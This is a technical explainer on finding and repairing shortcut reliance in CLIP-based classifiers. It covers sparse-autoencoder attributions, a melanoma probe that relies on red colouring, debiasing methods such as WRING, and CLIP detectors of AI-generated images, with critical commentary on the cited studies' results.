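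For this search they used strong activation as a rough stand-in for relevance, so that the result wouldn't depend on a particular prompt. In their deletion tests, the most active feature in the two largest models sometimes contributed nothing to the score or even lowered it. So a watermark feature is a reason to look for classes whose scores depend on watermarks, but it isn't a failure in itself.

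The alarm also depends on whether the SAE has learned the cue as a separate feature and whether people recognise it. A feature for file compression would correctly match no class name, but its top images might look like an arbitrary mix of photos, so a reviewer could easily dismiss the feature as uninterpretable.

The *z-score alarm* looks for features that contribute more than they usually do. For each class, the researchers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a feature's attribution over training images of that class. For a new image they then calculate

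$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

and flag the feature if z is above 3. Suppose a "water" feature adds 0.010 to the "beaver" score on average over beaver photos, with a standard deviation of 0.004. On a photo of an empty lake it adds 0.025, so z is 3.75. If the lake also scores highly for "beaver", the developer has found a photo in which water seems to stand in for the animal.

The threshold of 3 is a convention for roughly normal data. If attributions were normal and independent, a single feature would exceed it about once in 740 images, but with 64 active features, about one ordinary photo in 12 would have at least one feature above it by chance. SAE attributions are unlikely to be normal, because most features are at zero on most images. A feature that is almost always off for beavers has a tiny σ, so even a weak activation can give a large z. The central limit theorem, which Dreyer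 and colleagues also cite to justify the method for large samples, applies to averages and doesn't make individual attributions normal. The z-score is best treated as a way to choose what to inspect.

### More than 220 failures

Dreyer and colleagues used the z-score alarm to search a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. They took every fifth ImageNet training image, about 200 per class, and computed the usual attributions for each class name. They then looked for images from other classes that scored no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the class's own images. They flagged features on these images that had a z-score above 3 and at least ten non-zero activations, and reviewed those features by hand.

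| Type of failure | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | "crane" (bird or machine), "jaguar" (animal or car), "kite" (bird or toy) |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "cabbage butterfly", "Egyptian cat" |
| Text in images | 21 | logos and other lettering |
| Spurious cues | 57 | water for "beaver", fishermen for "fish" |

Several examples come from the code repository of Dreyer and colleagues. Two thirds of the cases involve a class name that is ambiguous or made of several words. If a photo of a construction crane scores highly for "crane", CLIP has matched a legitimate meaning of the word, and the user needs a better prompt. With a compound noun, an image can score highly by matching only part of the name. For example, a photo of a cabbage with no butterfly can score highly for "cabbage butterfly".

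The alarm may have found fewer than 57 new spurious cues. The benchmark that the researchers built from these cases includes 50 ImageNet artefacts that Neuhaus and colleagues published in 2023, and the paper doesn't state whether they are among the 57. If they are, the alarm found only seven new ones, and the total is well below 220. The paper also doesn't state how many flags the researchers rejected during the manual review, so it is unclear how often the alarm is right.

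An image can score high for the wrong class and still be classified correctly. A zero-shot classifier would still label a photo of a construction crane correctly if the right class name scored higher than the bird class "crane". The high score is a more direct problem in image search, where a user who types "crane" gets the images that score highest for that word.

### Text prompts against linear probes

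Dreyer and colleagues used the benchmark to compare text prompts with linear probes. For each case, they used the AUROC to measure how well a classifier's score separated true images of the class from the misleading ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true image scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

Text prompts, whose embeddings don't depend on the dataset, were more robust than linear probes to spurious cues, but they did much worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. The result for ambiguous names is plausible, because a probe for "crane" learns from photos of the bird and none of the machine. Larger CLIP models generally did better.

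The way the researchers collected the cases probably exaggerates the size of both differences, though their direction is easier to believe. They found the ambiguous names by looking for images on which text prompts gave misleadingly high scores, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage. The 50 artefacts from earlier work are specific to ImageNet, so a probe trained on ImageNet is likely to learn such cues.

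The prompt experiments are more directly useful to a developer. Dreyer and colleagues tried adding templates such as "an image of a …", using ImageNet's full class names instead of only the part before the first comma, and doing both. The table shows the change in AUROC, with standard errors:

| Type of failure | Templates | Fuller description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
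| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in images | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Fuller descriptions helped most with ambiguous words. Templates had no clear effect on ambiguity, unsurprisingly, since "an image of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane". The researchers suggest that longer prompts reduce the influence of text in the image because a short printed word then matches less of the prompt. Neither fuller descriptions nor templates helped with spurious cues, so a developer who finds that "beaver" depends on water will have to change something other than the wording, such as the classifier or its training data.

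### Starting from the errors instead

Developers can also look for failures without opening the model at all. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, describe a method that needs only a set of images, the model's confidence on each, and a long list of sentences:

1. Split the images into easy ones, on which the model is confident, and hard ones, on which it isn't.
2. Embed all the images with OpenCLIP, and cluster the easy and the hard ones separately.
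3. Measure how similar each sentence is to the centre of each cluster.
4. Pair every hard cluster with the nearest easy one, and keep the sentences that fit the hard cluster better.

Comparing a hard cluster with the nearest easy one matters because the sentence that best fits a cluster usually describes its subject rather than what makes it hard. Suppose "a sheep" has a similarity of 0.30 with the hard cluster and 0.29 with the easy one, while "an animal in a barn" has 0.28 and 0.18. "A sheep" fits the hard cluster best, but "an animal in a barn" better distinguishes it from the easy cluster. In their evaluation, Csurka and colleagues count a sentence as describing a failure if the model performs worse than its average, by a chosen margin, on the images the sentence applies to.

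This method works for any model and task, including segmentation, and doesn't require users to know the error types in advance. Its main disadvantage is that it finds conditions that accompany failure, which may not be the features the model uses. For example, photos taken in barns might be hard because they are dark, not because they show barns. A feature attribution could help to distinguish these causes, because a darkness feature and a barn feature would have separate contributions.

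Splitting images by confidence can miss failures caused by shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. The method would probably group a photo of an empty lake with a high "beaver" score with the easy images, and so would never look for the cause of the error. Dreyer and colleagues search specifically for images that score high for a class they don't show. Csurka and colleagues let users split by actual performance instead, which avoids the problem if the images have labels.

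Some newer tools combine the two approaches. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AttributionScanner, which groups images by the model's attributions rather than by appearance alone and needs no extra image labels. It also mentions VISLIX, which uses large pretrained models to write explanations of error patterns.

### A search through the weights

A more recent attempt at automatic discovery uses the model's weights as well as its activations. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. It turns the input of each MLP into a few active features, and uses the features of one layer to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones. The weight of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

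$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two features and adds up everything that s writes into them. The inner product measures how strongly this total activates t. The result does not depend on any particular image.

To look for spurious cues, Chen and colleagues take the feature with the most influence on a class and search for earlier features that connect strongly to it but are rarely active at the same time on images of the class. A strong connection suggests that the model relies on the earlier feature, and rare co-activation suggests that this feature isn't part of the object. The method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported. Both examples come from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so they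 show that the search can rediscover known shortcuts in that model, but not what it would find in CLIP.

The definition also leaves out many important shortcuts. Beavers are usually photographed near water, so a water feature would often be active on beaver photos. If the model also relied on it heavily, the method would classify it as one of what Chen and colleagues call "causal concepts". It would misclassify the grass behind most sheep in the same way. The z-score alarm can detect such cues because it uses photos of other classes, where water or grass appears without the animal.

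Chen and colleagues warn that interference can give features large connection weights even when they rarely occur together. To correct for this, they multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together across the data. But they also define a spurious cue partly by rare co-activation on images of the class, so some interference could still be mistaken for a shortcut.

They did test on CLIP whether the corrected weights identify important features. For 50 ImageNet classes, they mean-ablated the ten features with the largest corrected weights, and accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Ablating the ten features with the largest uncorrected weights lowered it only to 48%, and ablating random features did not lower it. So the corrected weights help identify which features CLIP needs, whether or not those features are legitimate.

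Chen and colleagues also repaired a linear probe on Waterbirds, using CLIP's ViT-B/32. They traced the features behind the predictions separately for training photos with water and with land backgrounds. They treated features found in only one of the two sets as background features and ablated them:

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
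| SAE features | 99% | 53% |
| Transcoder features | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

The method chooses the features automatically, but the user must first sort the photos by background, so the repair again requires knowing the shortcut in advance. The table also omits birds on water. Part of the gain could therefore come from the classifier predicting "waterbird" more often overall, which would fit the small loss on landbirds. The random ablation shows that such shifts can be large, since it made the classifier label nearly every bird on land a landbird.

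### Switching a suspected feature off

An attribution raises a developer's suspicion, but Labarta and colleagues, from the same research group as Dreyer, argue that it can't confirm that suspicion. They built a web tool in which a user picks a feature with a high attribution, changes its activation, and sees the new prediction. The user sets a control m between −1 and 1, and the tool replaces the activation a with a(1 + m), so −1 removes the feature and 1 doubles its activation.

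Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried the tool on two problems in CLIP. In one, text in the picture caused a wrong classification. In the other, changing the person in a photo from a man to a woman moved the prediction towards a lower-status job, such as from doctor to nurse. Participants first saw only the attributions and were then given the controls. All eight moved from inspecting features to testing hypotheses about them, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible the explanation sounded. Because everyone saw the attributions before using the controls, some of the change may come from growing familiarity with the tool.

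For features in the last layer, setting a feature to zero and recomputing the score gives exactly the quantity that activation times gradient estimates, so this test is only partly independent of the attribution. It can reveal errors in the estimate and show whether the feature is decisive, but it can't show that the label "woman" is right, or that a different photo of the same person would have the same effect.

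The last layer may also be a poor place to intervene. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed SAE features to reduce reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds, separate attributes in CelebA and defend against misleading text, and found that this worked best in the middle layers. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss what happens in earlier layers by focusing on the final one. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10 to 15% of SAE features in CLIP could meaningfully steer the output.

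All eight participants corrected both kinds of error with the controls. Some did so without identifying the cause or the feature responsible, so a corrected prediction is weak evidence that the user understood the failure. Participants worried that removing a feature could have side effects elsewhere, and that a correction for one image might not work on others.

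## A melanoma classifier that relied on red colouring

To fix errors on more than one photo at a time, a developer has to repair the classifier itself. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a linear probe that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Their feature attributions suggested that the probe treated red colouring as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. They checked this by making the photos redder, then trained a second probe that depended less on the colour.

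### Two colour features

The photos came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-ups of skin lesions taken through a lighted magnifier (dermoscopic images). Dreyer and colleagues embedded them with WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, then fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings of 3,629 melanoma photos (80% of those in the collection) and 4,000 photos of other lesions.

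To explain the probe, they trained an SAE with 30,000 features on ISIC photos from 2019, 2020 and 2024, and applied the same activation-times-gradient attribution as before. Some of the most relevant features for "non-melanoma" had medically plausible labels, such as "smooth border". Two others, with mean relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%, responded to shades of red and pink. They interpreted both features as artefacts of the background.

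The paper describes these percentages as relevance to the model's output, but doesn't define the total. They are most naturally read as shares of the relevance of all features. On that reading, an equal split among the 64 active features would give each about 1.6%, and the red feature has three times that. The figures are not percentages of photos or of errors, so they don't show how much accuracy depends on red.

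### Doubling the red in a photo

Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red value of every pixel, capped it at the maximum, and ran the test photos through the encoder and the probe again:

| Test photos | Original | Red doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, correctly classified | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Non-melanoma, correctly classified | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The share of melanomas that the probe missed doubled, from about 20% to 40%, although average accuracy barely changed. Extra red pushed the probe towards answering "non-melanoma" for both kinds of photo, which is wrong for melanomas but correct for the others. The standard errors were all below 2.4 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

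The edit is stronger evidence than the attribution. The researchers called the feature "red" because of the photos that activated it most, and those photos might also have shared a camera or a diagnosis. The edit changes the colour but not the patient, the diagnosis or the camera. The altered photo also goes through the whole encoder, so the result doesn't depend on the SAE, its labels or the gradient. The attribution had predicted which way the answers would move, so the test could have contradicted it.

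The edit recoloured the lesion as well as the skin around it, so the test does not show that the *background* was responsible. Suppose pale skin has red, green and blue values of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and a dark lesion has 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The edit raises the skin's red value by a quarter, to the maximum of 1.00, but doubles the lesion's to 0.60, so the lesion changes more than the skin. The lesion also becomes brighter, and a probe that uses darkness as a sign of melanoma would then miss more melanomas even if it did not use redness. Doubling the green channel instead, brightening all three channels equally, or recolouring only the skin around the lesion would help to separate these explanations.

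Doubling the red is also a large change. The 20.6-point drop shows that the probe is sensitive to colour, but not how many ordinary melanomas it misses because the photo is reddish.

### Training the probe to ignore red

The repair changes how the probe learns from the embeddings, without changing the encoder. Dreyer and colleagues first estimated a red direction u. They averaged the embeddings of non-melanoma photos on which the red feature's activation was above 2.5, then subtracted the average embedding of non-melanoma photos on which it was below 1.0. Using only non-melanoma photos prevents the direction from simply pointing from one class to the other.

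During training they then moved each embedding x by a random amount along this direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the noise. The main experiment used α = 0.5, so an embedding moved by at most a quarter of u in either direction.

The noise is unrelated to the diagnosis, so it raises the average training loss of a probe that relies on red. Suppose a full step along u changes the probe's score by 4, and a melanoma photo has a score of 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of melanoma. The noise can raise the score to 1 or lower it to −1. The logistic loss is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 1.31 at −1. The last two losses average 0.81, which is higher than 0.69, because lowering the score increases the loss more than raising the score reduces it.

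More generally, if w is the probe's weight vector and q its predicted probability of melanoma, small noise adds on average about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{24}\,q(1-q)\,(w\cdot u)^2$$

to the loss for a photo. The probe can lower this cost by reducing w · u, its sensitivity to the red direction, while keeping its weights in directions at right angles to u.

After this training, doubling the red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, with standard errors of about two points. Stronger noise reduced the drop further. Making the probe less sensitive to u, the direction found using the SAE feature, thus removed about three quarters of the accuracy loss. This suggests that most of the effect of added red reached the probe through u.

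The remaining 5.1 points could come from colour information in other directions. The SAE had separate features for red and pink, but the repair used only one direction, based on the red feature.

### Redness can be evidence of melanoma

Both colour features became less relevant after the repair, and the red one now counted towards melanoma rather than against it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this change valid if the feature reflects the lesion itself, and cite a medical article on amelanotic melanoma, a type with little or no pigment that can look pink or red. But they did not test whether the feature now responds to the lesion or still responds to the surrounding skin. The noise only pushes w · u towards zero, so it doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal may have happened because the SAE feature's direction differs somewhat from u.

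The edited photos show that the probe relies on red, but they don't show that this is always a mistake. Some melanomas are red, and a repair that suppresses all redness could make the probe worse at recognising them. The researchers would need to measure accuracy on red melanomas separately to check this.

They would also need photos from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. ISIC 2019 combines several earlier collections, so redness may partly reflect which clinic or camera produced a photo. If red photos mostly showed harmless lesions at one hospital and melanoma at another, a probe trained at the first would fail at the second. The published test used the same collection and altered the same colour that the repair had targeted, so it doesn't show whether the probe also relies on rulers, pen marks or hair, or whether the repair made it rely on them more.

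Researchers can look for such links in the data before training a classifier. In 2024, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues published MONET, an image-text model for this kind of work, in *Nature Medicine*. Its image encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, MONET was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from textbooks and PubMed, a database of medical papers. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that MONET can label dermatological concepts in photos more accurately than models trained on earlier hand-labelled datasets, and that dermatologists verified its labels.

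With a model like this, an auditor could score every photo for "redness" and compare the averages by diagnosis and by hospital. A difference would point to a possible shortcut in the data, whereas an attribution suggests whether a particular classifier has learned it. However, the auditor has to think of redness first, while the SAE found the colour without anyone specifying it. The same review describes a method by Yan and colleagues that converts a skin-cancer model's features into concept scores, so that people can find and remove misleading cues during training.

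### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If the noise in the melanoma repair were very strong, the probe would put no weight along u. It would then behave as if the red direction had been deleted from every embedding. Deleting a direction from every embedding is called *projection debiasing*, a common repair for CLIP.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied it to the text embeddings that a zero-shot classifier uses as weights. They embed prompts that describe the unwanted attribute, such as different backgrounds, and put these vectors in the columns of a matrix A. The projection

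$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

removes everything in an embedding that a combination of those columns can produce. Because prompts give only a rough estimate of the right directions, they also adjust the matrix with pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the attribute is gone.

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show how this repair can increase other biases. They measure the bias of a text query v between two groups as the difference between its cosine similarities to them. If P_C v is the part of v that the projection removes, and a second concept D lies at right angles to everything removed, then

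$$\text{bias}_D(\text{after}) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v - P_C v\rVert}\;\text{bias}_D(\text{before})$$

The projected vector is shorter than the original, so the fraction is greater than 1 and the bias for D grows. If the two concepts overlap, the formula has a second term that can raise or lower the bias.

Their alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), replaces the removed part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group:

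$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - P_C v + \lVert P_C v\rVert\, w$$

Here w is the unit vector within the removed subspace that has the same cosine similarity to each group. Suppose the query "a loyal dog" leans towards jungle backgrounds and towards corgis. In this invented example all the directions are at right angles, and the query has no component for other breeds:

| Query | Jungle | Snow | Corgi | Everything else | Length | Background bias | Breed bias |
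|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8.06 | 0 | 0.50 |
| WRING | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 7 | 9.00 | 0 | 0.44 |

Both edits remove the preference for jungle over snow, but projection raises the breed bias from 0.44 to 0.50.

The formula is less informative about search results. Shortening a query raises its similarity to every image by the same factor, which can't change their order. The order changes because the background no longer affects the ranking, so breed can account for more of the remaining differences. The size of this effect depends on the images, so it has to be measured.

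Gerych and colleagues did this with photos of faces and dogs. They removed one bias, such as gender, and checked what happened to another, such as race. Their bias measure for search is the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole collection. These are the results when they estimated the group directions from images:

| Model | Targeted bias before | After projection | After WRING | Other bias, projection | Other bias, WRING |
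|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% ± 17.4 | +0.4% ± 4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% ± 20.5 | −1.5% ± 3.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% ± 16.4 | +1.6% ± 2.4 |

WRING removed the targeted bias about as well as projection did and changed the other bias much less. Projection's effect on the other bias varied widely, and for OpenCLIP the average increase was small compared with that variation. Neither method reduced the targeted bias much when the directions were estimated from text prompts, so a developer who wants to use WRING needs example images of each group.

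The advantage was smaller for classification. In a hair-colour task on CelebA, correcting for gender raised worst-group accuracy across gender groups from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with WRING. For groups defined by age, skin tone or nose shape, which neither method targeted, the two were within a point of each other. The accuracy gap between skin tones grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with WRING.

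Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, defend a form of projection. They criticise methods that replace only the few numbers in an embedding most closely linked to an attribute, because they find that bias spreads over several directions. Their method removes the whole subspace from which a linear classifier can predict the attribute, then adds back a neutral average. They report an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness metrics, with little loss in task performance. In a comparison by Gerych and colleagues, a method that replaces individual numbers lowered the targeted bias in ViT-L/14 only from 0.167 to 0.146, which supports their criticism of such methods. But better scores on the chosen metrics don't rule out an increase in an unmeasured bias, the side effect that WRING addresses.

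*Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, the announcement of WRING by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, uses medicine to explain why such side effects matter. But the WRING experiments included no medical images, and applying WRING to the melanoma embeddings could leave some of the shortcut in place, because it keeps the length of the part of an embedding that it replaces. If redder photos have a longer part in the colour subspace, a newly trained probe could still learn from that length.

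A retrained probe can also shift to another shortcut because, once red stops helping, training gives more weight to whatever else separates the classes. That could be the shape of the lesion or a mark left by one hospital's camera. The noise repair carries this risk too, so a developer should compare the new probe's attributions with the old ones and test any cue whose attribution has grown.

### Fine-tuning without adding features

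A developer with enough labelled photos may want to fine-tune the encoder as well as fit a classifier, but this can make the earlier explanations useless. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then applied an SAE trained on the original model. Only 19% of the original features remained active on the same images, and the SAE's reconstructions were worse than predicting the average embedding.

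Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^{0}=0}\lvert s_k^{\text{ft}}\rvert$$

Here Δr and Δs are the changes in an image's embedding and in its SAE activations since fine-tuning began. The first penalty discourages changes that the SAE's directions can't express. The second grows if features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning become active. With p = 2,048 features and exactly 16 active per image, the encoder can adapt with the least penalty by strengthening some of the existing 16 and weakening others. The SAE stays fixed during fine-tuning, and the finished classifier runs without it.

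In one example, the original model labelled a pirate ship as a schooner. SAE-FT kept the schooner feature active but made the pirate-ship feature stronger, and the label became correct. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet with average accuracy on four shifted versions of it, such as sketches. The simple penalty in the third row limits the squared change in the embedding and uses no SAE.

| Version of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Shifted tests |
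|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Nearly all the gain in robustness comes from keeping the embedding close to the original, and the simple penalty does this almost as well as SAE-FT. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is marginal. SAE-FT had a clearer lead on photos from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 38.1 compared with 34.7, though its results varied by 1.6 between runs. SAE-FT was also sensitive to the SAE's settings. Using 32 active features instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, reduced accuracy on one of the shifted tests from 52.6% to 46.3%.

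The main benefit for debugging is that the old dictionary still works after fine-tuning, so a developer can see which features gained or lost strength. SAE-FT kept 78% of the active features, compared with 67% for the simple penalty.

The method would probably not have prevented the melanoma shortcut. The second penalty applies only to features that were inactive before, and the red feature had an average activation of 1.17 on the lesion photos. Wherever it was already active, fine-tuning could strengthen it without that penalty. The developer would have to identify the shortcut first, then add a penalty on the red feature. Morelli and colleagues did not test the method on medical images or on a dataset with a planted shortcut.

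## Detectors of AI-generated images built on CLIP

The usual CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images is a linear probe trained to tell them from photographs. Each new generator changes what generated images look like, so the features that distinguish them from photographs may change too. Similarly, redness might be evidence against melanoma in one hospital's photos and for it in another's.

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* that a detector trained on a handful of images from one generator also worked on many others, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and Firefly. More recent tests show that how well such a detector works on other generators depends heavily on its training images.

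### Accuracy within and across datasets

Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, trained probes on three datasets:

- CNNSpot consists mostly of images from GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older type of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. All the generated training images come from one GAN, ProGAN.
- SynthBuster+ matches 1,000 photographs with images from 13 generators, mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.
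- SynthCLIC, which the researchers built themselves, uses photographs from an image-compression competition. Google's Gemini described each photo, and four recent generators made an image from the description. SynthBuster+ includes the same four generators.

The encoder was a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. The probe used the 1,024 numbers of the class token before the final projection, because the projection may discard information that helps detection.

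The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every generated image scores above every photograph and about 0.5 if the detector guesses. CF-Eval is an outside benchmark with 21 generators.

| Training data | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot | CF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
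| All three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Generators missing from the training data explain only some of the failures. The probe trained on SynthBuster+ had training images from all four SynthCLIC generators. It scored 0.99 or 1.00 on these generators within SynthBuster+, but only 0.58 to 0.67 on SynthCLIC, which has different photographs and descriptions. Willi and colleagues had noticed that the SynthBuster photographs were mostly outdoor and street scenes and often too bright. A probe could do very well on that dataset partly by learning to recognise its photographs.

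In the other direction, the probe's score depended more on the generator. The probe trained on SynthCLIC scored 0.95 to 0.98 on the four SynthBuster+ generators that also appear in SynthCLIC, but 0.57 on GLIDE and 0.43 on DALL-E 2, which are older.

### Reading a probe's weights as words

Since a zero-shot classifier uses text embeddings as its weights, a probe's learned weights can be compared with text embeddings to see which words they resemble. Gaintseva, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images*, trained one probe per generator and looked up the nearest entries in CLIP's text vocabulary:

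| Generator | Some of the nearest words | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | blurred, blurry, blur | 0.13, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Kandinsky | uv, fluor, renders | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 |
| CycleGAN | manatee, deeplearning, generative | 0.14, 0.13, 0.11 |
| StarGAN | schwarzenegger, oprah, zlatan | 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | gouache, bild, vscocam | 0.08, 0.08, 0.07 |

"Blurred" describes a plausible flaw in GLIDE's images. The celebrity names reflect the dataset, since all the images used for StarGAN were faces. A feature that every image shares can't separate the two classes, but it can act as the constant term that these probes lacked.

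The similarities are very low. In 768 dimensions, the best match between one random direction and about 49,000 others would have a cosine similarity of around 0.15. This comparison is rough, because text embeddings are not random and many are close to each other, but it means that a nearest word needs other evidence to support it, such as the images themselves.

Gaintseva and colleagues found that probes whose weights were closer to a word's embedding tended to transfer worse. The probe for Stable Diffusion 1.4 transferred best, and its nearest word had a similarity of only 0.08, compared with about 0.12 to 0.14 for most others. They recommend building training sets for which no understandable word lies close to the difference between the average generated and the average real embedding. The finding is based on about a dozen generators, and a probe with no nearby word could still rely on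 a narrow cue that is hard to name. Resolution may be such a cue, since the photographs that the probes most confidently mistook for generated images were mostly high-resolution.

### Cues from pairs of opposites

Willi and colleagues replaced single words with 168 pairs of opposites, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". ChatGPT proposed the pairs, with instructions to describe photographic qualities and avoid objects. If t⁺ and t⁻ are the normalised text embeddings of the two descriptions in pair q, the cue direction is

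$$v_q = \frac{t_q^{+} - t_q^{-}}{\lVert t_q^{+} - t_q^{-}\rVert}$$

An image's cue score is the dot product of its embedding with v_q. The subtraction cancels much of what the two descriptions share, including the general offset between texts and images.

The researchers correlated each cue score with the detector's score, separately for photographs and generated images, and averaged the two correlations. If they had pooled the images, any cue that differed between the classes would have correlated with a good detector's score, even if the detector did not use that cue.

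They also compared each of the 1,712 generated test images in SynthCLIC with the photograph whose description it was made from. This gives the average change in a cue, in units of the standard deviation of that change:

| Cue | Correlation with "generated" score | Change from photograph to generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean framing | +0.33 | +0.83 |
| Clean low-light rendering | +0.31 | +0.90 |
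| Instant-film texture | −0.30 | −0.71 |
| Documentary look | −0.22 | −0.69 |

The generated images look more polished than the photographs, and the detector gives more polished images higher scores. No single cue accounts for much of the variation in scores within a class. A correlation of 0.33 corresponds to 11% of that variation, and the median correlation across the 168 cues was 0.12.

Some labels are doubtful. The largest change, +1.03, was towards "streaked-background panning", the background blur that comes from following a moving subject with the camera. Few of the generated images are likely to have this blur, so the direction may respond to something related, such as smooth backgrounds.

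The cues also leave out part of the signal. On SynthCLIC, the detector had an AUROC of 0.921. A probe on the projected embedding, which can be compared with text, reached 0.893, and a probe given only the 168 cue scores reached 0.834. Willi and colleagues stress that the last figure measures what the cues can predict, not what the detector uses. They treat the cues as descriptions rather than causes. Dreyer and colleagues edited photographs to test the effect of redness, but Willi and colleagues did not do this for their cues.

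The description is at least reproducible. Retraining the detector from different random starting points left the list of cue correlations almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the detector was split into eight directions to be interpreted separately, the rank correlation was 0.12, so the paper interprets only the detector's overall direction.

### The cue stays but its meaning reverses

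When Willi and colleagues applied the SynthCLIC detector to CNNSpot, its scores still correlated with broadly similar cues, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two lists of cues. But they report an AUROC of 0.094, so a photograph scored higher than a generated image in about 91% of pairs. The strength of this reversal varied by generator, with an average precision of 0.33 for ProGAN and 0.74 for CRN.

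For example, suppose polish averages 5 for photographs, 7 for images from recent diffusion models and 2 for images from old GANs. A probe trained on the photographs and the diffusion images learns to treat polish as a sign that an image was generated. It then gives the GAN images lower scores than the photographs, which means it rates them as more likely to be real. The explanation "polish raises the score" is correct on both datasets, even though the probe fails on the GAN images.

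A probe trained on CNNSpot used different cues to detect generated images than the SynthCLIC probe did. Its cue correlations had almost no relation to the SynthCLIC probe's (rank correlation 0.008), and it gave more weight to compression and other processing artefacts.

Polish distinguishes the two classes in SynthCLIC, so a test on held-out SynthCLIC images would not reveal a problem. But a developer who knows from the explanation that the detector relies on polish can predict that it may miss images from crude generators, and images that someone has asked a good generator to make grainy and badly framed. It may also mislabel skilled photographers' work as AI-generated. The developer can test these predictions before releasing the detector.

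### Why the images separate at all

CLIP can detect AI-generated images although it wasn't trained to, possibly because some captions in its training data say that an image was made by AI. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) compared generated images with candidate texts and found that newer encoders matched them strongly with "AI generated". On one set of images, this text scored 0.68 with MetaCLIP, from 2023, and 0.86 with PE, from 2025. The paper does not definitively claim that captions are the cause, because retraining such large models under controlled conditions would cost too much. If encoders do learn this from captions, they may do worse on images from generators that appeared after their training data was collected.

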